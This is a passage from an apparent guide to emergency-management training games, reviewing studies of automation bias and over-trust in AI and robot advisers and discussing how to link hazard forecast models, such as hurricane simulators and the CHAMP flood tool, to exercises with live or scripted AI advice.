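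People were somewhat selective about when they switched. They were less likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, and less likely to switch from "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it beforehand than those who switched (about 66 versus 49 out of 100 in the first experiment). Those who switched were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have deferred to the robot while still unsure that it was right.

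Older research with flight simulators gave the field its distinction between errors of omission and errors of commission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people monitoring a simulated flight with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report (omission). They also followed its recommendations when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it (commission). This result matters for game design because the aid, like a good forecast, was usually right, and its users had a sound way to check it.

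### Screeners and trauma doctors

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public. Professionals might be harder to mislead, or they might be busier and more set in their ways. Some evidence on this comes from airports and hospitals.

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared certified airport screeners with students who had never done the job. Each person searched 265 X-ray images for a gun or knife, with up to 20 seconds per image. Half of each group could switch on an aid that warned of a weapon or drew a frame around it. The aid never missed a bag with a weapon, but a quarter of its warnings were faulty because either the bag was harmless or the frame was around the wrong object.

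The aid helped the students tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, raising their discrimination score (d′) from 1.15 to 1.49. The screeners' score barely improved, from 2.29 without the aid to 2.33 with it. But when the aid gave a warning, the screeners declared the bag dangerous 76% of the time and the students only 58% of the time.

The two groups' trust ratings didn't differ significantly, so this result doesn't show that the professionals trusted the machine more. The experiment also didn't record what people thought before they saw a warning, and a trained screener who sees a gun will call the bag dangerous with or without a red frame. Chavaillaz and colleagues point out that the screeners' 76% almost equals the 75% of warnings that were correct, and suggest that experience had taught the screeners to judge the aid's reliability. That is possible, but the similar percentages don't show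 that they followed the correct warnings. Three of the fifteen screeners who had access to the aid never turned it on.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), from researchers at Drexel University and elsewhere, tested AI support for the first minutes of treating badly injured children. Trauma team leaders helped the researchers design two displays, one that summarised information about the patient and one that also gave recommendations. In an experiment with 35 clinicians, the display with recommendations significantly improved diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI, but the summary alone did not. Neither display changed how long the decisions took.

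Some of the clinicians nevertheless ignored the AI, or looked at its recommendation only after they had decided. Looking afterwards can be reasonable, because the clinician then has an independent judgement to compare with the AI's, but the recommendation can improve the decision only if it isn't yet final. An average gain in accuracy also doesn't show how the same clinicians would react to a wrong recommendation.

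*Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* followed 18 physicians who used a program called TraumaFlow in 30 trauma cases with real patients. The program influenced or contradicted 74 clinical actions, and the team neither carried out nor discussed 47% of its recommendations. The most common omission was tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, which the team did not give in ten cases where there was a possible reason to.

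The evaluators judged 16% of the recommendations inappropriate for the situation. Even if the doctors ignored all of those, they also ignored about 23 of the 62 sound recommendations (37%). They may have had good reason to ignore some of these, and may have missed others because nobody in the crowded trauma room looked at the screen. Either way, the doctors did the opposite of what people did in the smoke-filled corridor.

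### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in too many ways for any single comparison to isolate a cause, but comparing them all does rule out a few explanations.

| Experiment | Quality of the advice | Could people check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, aircraft | Wrong half the time | Yes, against a guide | Cadets followed 8% of wrong advice, the public 18% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, drone strikes | Random | No, the symbol had gone | People switched in 58% and 67% of disagreements |
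| Georgia Tech, staged fire | Earlier mistakes, then a real exit for most | Hardly, with smoke in the hallway | 37 of 42 followed the robot |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues, baggage | A quarter of warnings faulty | Yes, the X-ray stayed on screen | Screeners acted on 76% of warnings, students on 58% |

Some of the conflict comes from the rates having different denominators. Holbrook and colleagues' 58% counts only cases where the advice contradicted the person, while the 23% in the survey of 9,000 adults counts all answers. Random advice on a two-way choice would have contradicted people about half the time, so if hardly anyone switched when the adviser agreed with them, they changed roughly 46% of the contradicted answers, which is much closer to 58%.

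The 18% for wrong advice in the West Point comparison group is also too low to compare with Holbrook's figures, because it includes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no answer to change. If the group's first answers were no better than during practice, the rate among people who initially disagreed with the wrong advice would be about 35%. If their first answers were better than during practice, the rate would be nearer 18%. The same correction gives at most about 11% for the cadets, assuming they did at least as well as during practice. The cadets therefore still stand out, but the groups from the general public look more alike than the published percentages suggest.

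The cadets and the drone operators both committed to an answer first, so this step can't explain the difference between the two groups. Its absence may have contributed to the result in the fire, where nobody wrote down a preferred exit before the robot pointed to one. To find out, researchers would have to run the same emergency with and without this step.

Being able to check the advice looks more important. A cadet who doubted the AI could look at the tail of the aircraft again. In the drone task, participants could study the returning image for as long as they liked, but it no longer contained the information they needed, so they had to rely on their memory of something they had seen for less than a second. Comparing the easy and hard aircraft rounds tests this more directly, and the effect there was small. But much of the public could hardly do the task even with every feature visible,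 so hiding one in the hard rounds may have made little difference to them. The hard rounds also allowed less time, so the effect of checking can't be separated from the effect of time pressure.

Time pressure alone does not explain these results. The cadets switched the least even though they had only seconds to make their first identification, while Holbrook's participants switched far more despite having time to deliberate. Urgency might still have mattered in the fire. Georgia Tech reports that the researchers guessed the robot became an "authority figure" to people under pressure. A deadline probably does the most harm when it prevents a check that people would otherwise have made.

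Expertise also seems to protect people partly by letting them check the aid's output. An experienced screener recognises a knife without help, so the aid is less likely to mislead her when it wrongly frames a hairbrush. It also can't add much to what she knows, which is why the students gained from it and she didn't. The evidence that expertise in AI, rather than in the task, protects people is weaker.

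The adviser's record also matters, though again the results are inconsistent. In Wagner's virtual building, one earlier mistake cut the share of people who followed the adviser from 75% to 60%, but in the smoke experiment it made no visible difference. A consistently good record may be riskier than a mixed one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of automation research by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

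### The objection that participants felt safe

A sceptic could say that the volunteers knew they were not in danger and were trusting the experimenter rather than the robot. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette's team also wondered whether the volunteers had realised that the fire was fake, had followed the robot to be polite, or had thought they needed to follow it to complete the experiment.

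In the team's earlier virtual studies, people who had seen the robot make mistakes didn't trust it in the emergency, but in a real building with a smoke-filled corridor, people who had seen it make mistakes followed it anyway. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people followed a faulty robot because they felt safe. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a sense of real danger may increase reliance, perhaps because frightened people hand over responsibility. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differed in more than realism. Wagner, who worked on the staged fire, writes that physical experiments meant to confirm the virtual ones have had "mixed results".

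More direct tests of the objection are small or come from calmer settings. Poston, Lucas and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Safety Demand Characteristic Influence Human-Robot Interaction?*, gave 19 participants consent forms that described different levels of risk. Participants' views of the robot's features varied with the risk they had read about. This is a reason to take the problem seriously, but the sample is too small and the measure too dependent on opinion to estimate the problem's size. *Virtual reality check* compared a service robot in a real room, in virtual reality and on a screen, and found no evidence that trust differed between them. It involved no emergency, and its authors caution that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference.

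Politeness is easier to doubt as a reason for people switching their answers. In their second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues replaced the humanoid robot for some participants with a plain machine that, once the task began, displayed its answers in a text box and didn't react to anything people did. Participants switched in 65.1% of disagreements with this machine, compared with 67.9% for the humanoid. People who rated the robot as more intelligent also switched more often, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that participants believed in its competence and weren't just conforming. The ratings are weaker evidence because participants gave them after the task, and someone who had deferred to a robot several times might call it intelligent to make sense of having done so.

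Nobody has ruled out trust in the experimenter as an explanation for apparent over-trust in models. People who volunteer for research may assume that the researchers wouldn't give them a useless aid. Psychologists call cues that suggest to participants what the experimenter expects demand characteristics. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* presents two experiments on their effects and warns that researchers often leave them uncontrolled when a computer runs the session and the outcome is objective, such as performance. A review, *Experimental studies of human–robot interaction* (2020), describes recurring methodological flaws that may stop laboratory results from applying elsewhere.

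This doubt matters less to a game designer than to a psychologist, because a duty officer also has reasons to trust whoever put the model on her screen. Her agency bought it, somebody presumably tested it, and her superiors expect her to use it. If people follow a machine because an institution endorses it, they will do so at work as well as in the laboratory.

An institution's practices can also lead people to rely too much on automation. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings was part of the cause. Crews can follow such a practice without any personal bias towards automation, so an experiment with individuals answering alone would not reveal the problem.

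### Advice that is wrong half the time

Giving wrong advice in half the trials provides researchers with plenty of errors to count, but it also makes ignoring the adviser a good policy. A cadet who is right 77% of the time should never defer to an AI that is right 50% of the time, unless she can tell when its advice is right. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice could therefore reflect good judgement in each case or a general reluctance to change their answers. They were more willing to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested, which suggests some judgement, but the survey gave that description equally to right and wrong advice.

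Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also could not learn how bad the adviser was. The cadets received feedback only in practice, before they used the adviser, and Holbrook's participants received none. The experiments therefore show what people expect of an unfamiliar AI over ten or twelve decisions, but not how an officer behaves after a year with a flood model that has been right nearly every week.

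An officer in that position would meet errors that are rarer and harder to spot. Kahn and colleagues note that present-day AI tends to fail by producing something plausible but false. A robot circling in a corridor is therefore a poor proxy for a situation report that gives the wrong status for one bridge. The flight-simulator results and the review by Lyell and Coiera both suggest that people check less when an aid is usually right, so the share of wrong advice they follow could be well above the cadets' 8%, though these experiments don't show how far above.

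Measuring over-trust in a model that rarely fails would take far more decisions than most exercises contain. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, an officer who consults it 50 times will meet one error on average, and observing 20 errors would take about 1,000 consultations. Researchers can plant more errors, but people may treat a model differently if it fails more often.

An over-reliance rate also doesn't measure how much the advice helps. Suppose an officer working alone makes the right call 77% of the time, as the cadets did in practice, and her model is right 98% of the time. If she always follows it without checking, her over-reliance rate will be 100%, the worst possible score, but she will make two mistakes in every hundred decisions instead of 23.

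## Connecting a risk model to a game

The cadets and drone operators in the experiments made judgements that had no effect on the next question. An emergency manager's decisions affect later ones, because waiting for a better forecast leaves less time and fewer options. To train people for this, a game needs a hazard that develops, forecasts that change, and consequences that depend on both the hazard and the players' decisions.

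### The loop

Most games of this kind repeat the same steps. Suppose the players run a town behind a 5.2-metre levee, and the river is rising.

1. The program or the organisers hold the true state of the hazard. The river will peak at 5.4 metres in two days and flow over the levee.
2. A risk model, or a program that imitates one, forecasts the peak from incomplete information. It gives 4.9 metres, with a typical error of 0.6 metres.
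3. Players see part of this output, such as "peak 4.9 m, 31% chance of flooding".
4. They decide whether to evacuate the low streets, call out sandbag crews or wait.
5. A consequence model, which is a set of rules, works out the results from the decision and the true state. Evacuating might take 12 hours, and anyone still in the low streets when the water arrives will need rescuing.
6. The clock moves forward six hours, which may take seconds or half an hour of play.
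7. A new forecast appears. It now gives 5.1 metres with a typical error of 0.4, so the chance of flooding is 40%, and the players decide again.

The forecast errors in the second step are easy to simulate badly. If a simple program adds a new random error to the true peak at each update, players can cancel out much of the error by averaging the forecasts. The average of four forecasts with independent errors of 0.6 metres is typically only 0.3 metres off. Real forecasts issued six hours apart come from the same model and much of the same data, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them helps far less. Players would therefore learn a method in the game that doesn't work well on real forecasts.

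### What to hide from the players

The future course of the hazard has to stay hidden from players, or they have no use for a forecast. They also shouldn't know whether a disaster is coming. If every training storm hits the city, players will learn to evacuate regardless of the forecast. Large exercises have trouble avoiding this pattern, because organisers who have brought a dozen agencies together for a day have little reason to let the storm miss the city.

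Players should know roughly what an evacuation costs and how long it takes, as they would at work. But if they can see the exact rules of the consequence model, they may exploit them and ignore the emergency. The organisers also have to hide any fault they have planted in the forecast until the debriefing.

Games with several teams may also need to hide each team's moves from the others. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes a 1950s Cold War game at RAND, an American research organisation, in which players could see each other's boards. The laboratory that hosted the game complained that the visible boards made it "just a game" and prevented the referees from controlling what players knew.

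Players should be able to see the forecast's track record and the model's known limits. A real duty officer could look these up, and without them players have no basis for deciding how much to rely on the model.

### Three ways to connect the model

Organisers can run the model live, prepare a library of results in advance, or hand out results themselves.

| | Cost | Delay during play | Freedom for players | How it fails |
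|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live model | High to build, low for each extra run | Seconds to hours, depending on the model | Wide, within what the model can represent | It crashes, or produces a result that nobody has checked |
| Precomputed library | Computing and checking every scenario | Almost none | Limited to the scenarios in the library | Players do something that the library doesn't cover |
| Results from organisers | Low for software, high for staff time | Minutes, while someone finds or writes an answer | Players can try anything | Organisers improvise, and players take it for the model's output |

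A live model has to be fast because it computes each update during play. Detailed physical models are often too slow, so designers tend to use a simplified model. *Generation of Plausible Hurricane Tracks for Preparedness Exercises*, by Su, Rose and colleagues, describes one from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, built for a platform that helps US emergency managers plan evacuations. The user clicks a few points on a map and sets the storm's strength at each point and the time between them. The program then produces a complete storm in under a minute. It bases each movement on past storms that were in a similar place and moving similarly, and gradually pulls the track towards the next point so that the storm arrives on time.

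The laboratory wanted emergency managers to be able to train often and cheaply on their own computers. Fewer than 10% of them received training each year, according to Su and colleagues, and each session covered only one or two scenarios. The platform's predecessor also had a storm simulator, but people rarely used it because they had to enter each storm by hand and needed to know a lot about tropical cyclones. The new simulator's storms only have to be plausible. Su and colleagues had not yet tested them statistically, and they say that training requires less validation than deciding where to build a levee.

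With a precomputed library, organisers can use the best model they have, however slow, and check every result before anyone plays. The library's required size depends on whether players can change the hazard. Evacuating a city doesn't change the hurricane, so one run per storm is enough. But if players can open or shut a floodgate at six points in the game, each storm needs 2⁶ = 64 runs, or 3⁶ = 729 if the gate has three settings. Designers then have to restrict the choices or show the closest run available, which may not match what a player did if the choices were unusual. Designers can also combine a library with a live model. Su and colleagues, for example, were working on linking their live storm tracks to tables of coastal flooding that the US National Hurricane Center had already computed.

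Handing out results requires no software in the room. *A Four-Phase Serious Games Approach in the PARATUS Project* (Kulakowska, Atum and colleagues, 2026) describes four games that drew on risk studies in the Caribbean, Bucharest, Istanbul and the Alps. One lesson was that technical and local limitations require designers to be flexible about whether a game is on paper or on a computer. The weakness of handing out results is that they may not cover unexpected questions, such as what happens if players close a different bridge. An organiser can still answer from their own judgement, but players may think the answer came from the model.

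### The Hurricane Decision Simulator

The hurricane simulator for the Marines in New Orleans is an example of a full loop in which players can't affect the hazard. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Provides Early Warning Training Tool to Gulf Coast Marines*, the idea came from Robert McGuiness, who directed information management for Marine Forces Reserve. He describes it as a training tool that nobody should use during an actual hurricane.

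*The Online Hurricane Decision Simulator* (MacKenzie and Regnier, 2016) explains how the simulator generates storms. MacKenzie and Regnier took 14,882 observations of 542 storms from the National Hurricane Center's records for 1980 to 2014 and used an algorithm to sort them into 1,500 states. The observations in a state are alike in features such as the storm's position, speed and direction. To move a simulated storm forward six hours, the program chooses its next state at random, using the frequencies with which real storms moved from one state to another. This model is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one.

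The game's forecasts have to be wrong as often, and by as much, as real ones. In MacKenzie and Regnier's 2015 design, each state included both the storm's actual position and the official 48-hour forecast of its position, so the simulated forecasts could change from one update to the next much as real forecasts had. At 48 hours, real forecasts were off by about 90 miles on average, and between 1976 and 2000 they missed the time of landfall by more than 18 hours in over a fifth of cases.

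Players see the storm on a map with its most likely path and the chances of winds above 39, 58 and 74 mph over the next five days. They then make six decisions at set times, which Regnier and MacKenzie count back from the arrival of 39-mph winds. These winds reach the city before the storm's centre does, and an evacuation has to be over by the time they arrive.

| Hours before 39-mph winds | Decision |
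|---|---|
| 96 | Send an advance team to the alternate headquarters in Texas |
| 96 | Send liaison officers to local emergency operations centres |
| 72 | Send the rest of the relocation staff |
| 72 | Activate a team to stay behind if the others evacuate |
| 60 | Evacuate or shelter in place |
| 48 | Transfer command to the alternate headquarters |

If a player answers "no", they get the question again at the next forecast. Players can therefore always wait, but waiting leaves less time for the remaining steps, as does a storm that speeds up. A player can follow the timetable exactly and still be late, because the simulator can only count down to the storm's expected arrival.

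Other organisations act in the meantime. The city orders a mandatory evacuation if New Orleans is inside the forecast cone of a category 3 hurricane about 72 to 84 hours before landfall. The state evacuates in phases at 50, 40 and 30 hours. The simulator also reports what the Marines are doing, using a list of about 100 preparatory actions. For example, if the player sends the advance team, they get a message 12 hours later that the team has arrived and is setting up communications.

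After the storm makes landfall or dies out, the player learns what happened in New Orleans and sees when they made each decision relative to the actual landfall. A short narrative describes the costs of preparing and the harm that preparation prevented or could have prevented. It focuses on harm the player could have done something about, so it gives little weight to flood damage to buildings.

The simulator gives no score. MacKenzie and Regnier wanted players to judge for themselves whether a decision was good given what they knew at the time, and expected them to learn only over many storms.

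*Reserve Training Center Decision Support Tools* (Regnier and Hernandez, 2018) reports that the simulator made training cheaper, increased the number of storms people practised on, and shifted attention from carrying out the plan to deciding under uncertainty. In 2017 the developers added a second site, the reserve centre at Hialeah, Florida. The evidence that users came to understand the forecasts better was anecdotal at that point, but experiments with users had begun.

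### The CHAMP exercises in Rhode Island

The Marines in New Orleans practised with a simulated forecast, while emergency managers in Rhode Island practised with the system they would use in a real storm. In *Practice as You Play*, Adams, Becker and colleagues (2025) describe two functional exercises with Coastal Hazards Analysis, Modeling, and Prediction (CHAMP), which they developed at the University of Rhode Island.

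CHAMP combines a detailed model of coastal flooding, waves and wind with a database of local facilities. For each facility, someone who knows it well, usually its manager, has estimated the flood depth or wind speed at which it would stop working properly, what the consequences would be, and how long repairs would take. When the modelled water or wind passes that threshold, the facility appears on an online map with a description of the consequences. In a real storm, the team activates CHAMP 72 to 96 hours before landfall. The system takes in the National Hurricane Center's new forecast every six hours and can update the map within two hours.

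That is too slow for a three-and-a-half-hour exercise, so the team had to prepare the results in advance. The scenario covered the last 72 hours before landfall, which would normally include about a dozen forecasts. Players received four, at 72, 48, 24 and 12 hours before landfall. For each forecast, they opened the map, which looked and worked as it would in a real storm, identified their concerns and said what they would do.

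The team based the storm on Henri, which struck Rhode Island in August 2021. They chose it because its forecast track had shifted considerably east and west in the final three days, so the predicted damage changed with each update. The real Henri did little harm in the state, so the team tripled the forecast flood levels and multiplied the wind speeds by 1.7 to give players more to deal with. (These factors are roughly consistent, since the height of the water that wind pushes ashore grows with about the square of the wind speed.) The map labelled the storm "T/S Henri+", so anyone who remembered 2021 could have guessed where it would come ashore.

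Six people who staff the state's emergency operations centre played the first exercise in June 2023. The second, in December 2024, had eighteen players from the Coast Guard, the naval station at Newport, three state departments, and the municipalities of Providence, Newport and Bristol. One of the researchers ran both exercises, while evaluators recorded the players' comments and their own observations.

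The evaluators recorded that players used the map to find flooded roads, closed bridges, swamped sewage works and possible spills of hazardous material. Players connected these problems to decisions about opening shelters, evacuating low-lying areas, controlling traffic and warning the public. They said they usually start deciding on evacuations 36 to 48 hours before landfall, when the storm's destination may still be quite uncertain.

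Some predictions changed what players thought they had to plan for. The map showed that flooding would cut off Bristol and Warren, two towns on a peninsula, so neither residents nor help could get through once the storm had struck. The players concluded that they would have to decide early about moving vulnerable residents and find ways to keep essential services running. The Coast Guard realised that it would need to work with Bristol on a possible fuel spill at its waterfront station. The organisers hadn't expected federal and local players to co-ordinate directly.

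Players said CHAMP would help them persuade senior officials to act. They asked for the map to show nursing homes, shelters and evacuation routes, and for predictions of rainfall and river flooding, which CHAMP doesn't cover. Some thought small agencies would find a printed report easier to use than the interactive map.

After the first exercise, one player felt prepared to use CHAMP in a real storm, four were neutral and one did not feel prepared. After the second, 77% of the 17 players who answered felt prepared. The exercises may not explain the difference, because 65% of the second group already used CHAMP or an older hurricane tool, while most of the first group had heard of CHAMP but never used it.

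The first exercise also included a validation module, in which players compared CHAMP's predictions for a severe storm in December 2022 with photographs of the actual flooding. They found a close match and said that it made them less worried about relying on the system. Adams and colleagues recommend this step for building confidence, and it is certainly better than asking players to trust a model without evidence. But players checked the model against only one storm, which the developers had selected. It was a winter storm, not a hurricane with three times the flooding of Henri, and it did not show players where the model might fail.

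Adams and colleagues don't report any inject in which CHAMP was wrong. The scenario also stopped at landfall, so players had no simulated damage to compare with the predictions. The exercises show that emergency managers can navigate CHAMP and turn its output into plans, but not whether they would notice a bad prediction. Testing that would require a simulated storm, hidden from the players, whose effects sometimes differ from the map's predictions.

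### PREDIS: a game that tests the model

The CHAMP exercises tested a tool by watching people use it. In *Serious Games as a Validation Tool for PREDIS*, Rye and Aktas (2022) used a game to judge a model's output. PREDIS predicts how many people a disaster will harm from little more than its type, date and country. It then estimates what aid they need and ranks the organisations that could supply it. The first official UN assessment takes at least 72 hours, so even a rough early estimate could be useful.

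Twenty-two people with experience of disaster decisions and 22 without it each played in a session with a facilitator. They were supposed to read about a disaster, rank 20 suppliers using their own methods, and then rank them again with PREDIS. Nobody produced a ranking in the first part. In a pilot session, the expert had said things like "I will call any local supplier in the area". Rye and Aktas therefore had no baseline, and could only compare the two groups' rankings that PREDIS calculated from each person's stated preferences.

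Rye and Aktas's numbers don't support their conclusion that experts and non-experts decided similarly 71% to 86% of the time. They calculated how far apart the two groups' scores for the suppliers were, got errors of 29% and 14%, and subtracted these from 100%. But an average error of 29% doesn't mean that people disagreed in 29% of cases. The two percentages seem to be the same error, about 57 points, divided by the range of scores in each group (198 for non-experts and 395 for experts). The experts' top score of 500 is also impossible under the scoring rule as they describe it, because 22 people giving at most 20 points each could give a supplier no more than 440.

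Even real agreement would have been weak evidence that PREDIS is any good, because the same program produced both groups' rankings. Without the baseline, the claim that PREDIS leads to the same decisions faster is also untested, and rests on the experts' opinion that a trained person could use it within an hour. The experts' comments are more useful. 86% said they would use PREDIS in a real disaster if they had training, and all preferred a predicted range to a single number.

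Games that train players can run into the same problem. Most of the experts said they had some method for choosing suppliers, but it relied on trust and past contacts and didn't produce a ranked list. If a game requires an answer in the model's format, players may not be able to give one before they see the model's output. The organisers should run a pilot to check that people can answer the question unaided. If they can't, the organisers need a simpler question, such as which three suppliers to telephone first.

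### Learning the model instead of the world

A player who works through fifty simulated storms learns how the simulator's storms behave, including anything the simulator gets wrong. The more closely she pays attention, the better she learns those errors. If the simulator's 48-hour forecasts were off by 45 miles on average when real ones were off by 90, she would come to treat a 48-hour forecast as nearly settled, because that would match everything she had seen in training.

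The Hurricane Decision Simulator's designers tried to prevent this by matching forecast errors to real ones and including unusual storms. But their method has an average of only about ten observations per state (14,882 across 1,500 states). If storms in some state turn sharply once in a hundred times, the records for that state will probably contain no such turn, and the simulated storms will never make it. If the records happen to contain one, simulated storms will make the turn about once in ten times. The Lincoln Laboratory simulator partly avoids this problem by varying past movements slightly, so a storm can do something no recorded storm has done. But the user decides roughly where the storm goes, so a player can't learn from the simulator how often storms strike her town.

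Storm records also go out of date. Adams and colleagues argue that climate change is making past storms a less reliable guide to future ones, and a simulator built on storms up to 2014 can't reflect later changes.

A consequence model can also mislead players, and they have even less chance of noticing. They may have seen real forecasts fail, but few have evacuated a headquarters. If the rules assume that traffic moves twice as fast as it would in a real evacuation, players will learn to leave too late.

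### Criticism of rule-bound and computer-run wargames

Military gamers were arguing about this in the 1950s. Emery compares two versions of a Cold War game at RAND. The mathematicians' version had fixed rules and numbers for everything. Players jointly managed 19 countries with simple five-commodity economies, and a table gave the effects of a hydrogen bomb. At one level of attack, the target lost 50% of its capital and 30% of its population. Olaf Helmer, one of the mathematicians, wanted expert judgement to be used in building the model, not in playing the game.

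RAND's social scientists thought this absurd. In their view, the mathematicians' game still depended on judgement, which was now hidden in the choice of variables. The social scientists' own version had few fixed rules. Specialists played the governments of countries they knew, referees decided whether moves were feasible, and a "Committee on Nature" introduced events that no government controlled, such as famines and the deaths of important people.

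Players in the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times. In one early round, the United States and the Soviet Union began by bombing each other, and a third player representing the Middle East then occupied both. The social scientists played four rounds in 1955 and 1956 without using a nuclear weapon, and players described a crushing sense of responsibility.

Emery found that more nuclear use went with the mathematicians' game, which was rule-bound and set losses as fixed percentages. That game used pegboards, and RAND's computer-based games came later. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) cites Emery as showing that computer-assisted wargaming can lead to more nuclear use, which isn't quite what Emery found.

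It is uncertain whether the rules caused this difference. Emery argues that abstraction stopped players from feeling the weight of their decisions, but acknowledges that they may also have been uncommitted or deliberately testing the game's limits. The two versions also had different players. The social scientists' version had regional specialists and, in its last round, three senior diplomats. Later games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled on that version, support the finding that its players were restrained, since only two of 26 games crossed the nuclear threshold. The evidence that players of the more abstract version were less restrained comes from a few rounds of one game. More caution also isn't always better in emergency training, because an overcautious commander evacuates too often.

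The complaint about buried judgement applies more directly to games with a risk model. One of the RAND mathematicians predicted in 1954 that computers would let designers include far more factors without making the game more complicated for players. Computers did make this possible, and as a result players can't see most of the assumptions that determine their outcomes. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, Brewer and Blair warned in 1979 that computer simulations of crisis decisions could mislead policymakers because the simulations can't capture the complexity of real crises.

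There is also a good case for automation. In *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, Levin and Builder (1982) describe an automated RAND wargame in which machines also took the players' roles. They argue that this made the reasons for each action explicit and reproducible, so people could debate them. A human umpire's assumptions are hidden too, and the umpire may apply them inconsistently. But written assumptions help only if someone examines them, and players dealing with an approaching storm won't read the code.

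### Remedies

If the same flood model produces both the hidden hazard and the forecast, the forecast's errors will be tidier than they are in real life, because both rest on the same assumptions about how floods work. One remedy is to use one model for the hidden river and show players the output of another. The forecast will then sometimes fail for reasons that players can't detect from it, such as a culvert that only the hidden model includes. This costs more, and the two models may share the same mistakes. A cheaper option is to replay a past storm with the forecasts that people received at the time, since no model produced the outcome. However, organisers have to disguise the storm, and there are few to choose from.

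Players can also change the assumptions. After a round, they might lower the levee by 30 centimetres, halve the speed of traffic or move the storm's track 90 miles west, and see whether their decision still looks sensible. This requires a live model or a few extra runs in the library, though the social scientists at RAND did it without a computer. Their rules let players argue with the referee about whether a move was feasible, and let the referee resume play from an earlier move with different consequences.

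The simplest remedy is to tell players what the model leaves out. Adams and colleagues say players must understand what is and isn't in the data, and recommend a briefing or training session before play. CHAMP predicts damage only to facilities in its database, so a hospital with no warning on the map may be safe or may be missing from the database. Players who don't know this could make an error of omission even when everything on the screen is correct.

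Players may forget the model's limits two hours after a briefing, when a deadline is approaching. Organisers can test this with an inject about something the model doesn't cover. In a CHAMP exercise, the inject could be heavy rain upstream of an inland town. The map would show nothing there, and evaluators could record which players looked for a river forecast.

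## Choosing the AI adviser and the roles AI plays

The CHAMP map showed players which roads and sewage works might flood, and the players decided what to do about it. An AI adviser also recommends an action, so it can be wrong in more ways. The designer has to choose whether its errors come from a real system, such as a language model that answers players during the game, or from a script, in which the designer writes the advice and its mistakes beforehand.

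### A real adviser or a script

In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) used a real AI system as the adviser. They asked 25 people with no first-aid training to treat a mannequin that was bleeding from a deep shoulder wound, while ChatGPT played the emergency call taker. Participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT. The researchers told it how to behave, for example to ask one question at a time, but they didn't write its advice.

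ChatGPT's advice varied from caller to caller. It told 24 of the 25 to put pressure on the wound, but only 18 to keep pressing. It mentioned a tourniquet to five callers and moving the victim's body to 13, although both can do harm in the wrong situation. When it asked one caller whether the victim was conscious and breathing, she answered "no". It didn't ask which she meant, and a few replies later it told her to keep monitoring the victim's breathing.

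The main argument for using a real adviser is that a designer writing a script would probably not have thought of that mistake. With a real adviser, players meet the kinds of error such systems actually make and can practise asking follow-up questions. These callers hardly asked any. They mostly answered ChatGPT's questions, and none asked it for a specific instruction. The five callers who scored 3 or more out of 5 for their first aid reported almost the same trust in ChatGPT as the 20 who scored lower (18.0 and 18.6 on a scale from 5 to 25).

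But this set-up can't accurately measure the rate of over-reliance, because each caller received different advice and some may have received very little that was wrong. The experiment also used ChatGPT-3 in early 2024. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, so players might finish an exercise without seeing one.

A language model can give different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy to eight models, five times each. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports a range from 25% for the least consistent model to 72% for the most consistent. The researchers shuffled the answer options each time, which may account for some of the variation. Still, two teams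 that ask a live AI adviser whether to evacuate District 4 may get opposite recommendations.

If the AI adviser follows a script, every team gets the same wrong recommendation at the same moment, so organisers can compare teams and repeat the test next year. They can also choose an error that tests one skill, such as checking the age of the model's data. But a script contains only the errors its writer thought of, and it can't answer a question the writer didn't expect.

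As a compromise, organisers can put the scenario's main questions to a real system many times before the exercise, have specialists check the answers, and choose some right and some wrong ones to show every team.

| | What players practise | What organisers can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | Questioning a tool like the one at work | How each player questions and uses advice; error rates only over many decisions | It may make no errors, or make one that nobody notices |
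| Script | A particular check | Over-reliance and under-reliance, on the same advice for everyone | The errors may look staged |
| Recorded answers from a real system | Recognising errors that a real system has made | The same as with a script | Players can't ask follow-up questions |

For a short course, recorded answers are probably the best choice. Organisers could let a live model answer follow-up questions, but it might abandon the recorded recommendation as soon as a player challenged it.

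### CORA and the Operational Gaming Engine

The flood game from Carnegie Mellon and the American Red Cross uses live AI agents that suggest actions by chat and explain them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Decision-Making Games* lists it as Collaborative Operations & Resource Management with Agentic AI (CORA) and offers a public demonstration. The university's AI Institute for Societal Decision Making built the game, which takes place on a grid where floods spread, supplies and evacuees move, and one infrastructure failure can set off another. Chance affects events, so players can't simply memorize their sequence.

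Players must decide whether to send supplies at once or wait for better information, and whether to serve the worst-hit neighbourhood or the one that is easiest to reach. The second choice is difficult to score. An agent that recommends the neighbourhood that is easiest to reach puts efficiency ahead of fairness, and a player may reject its advice because they put fairness first. Organisers can count the rejection as under-reliance only if they have told players which goal to pursue.

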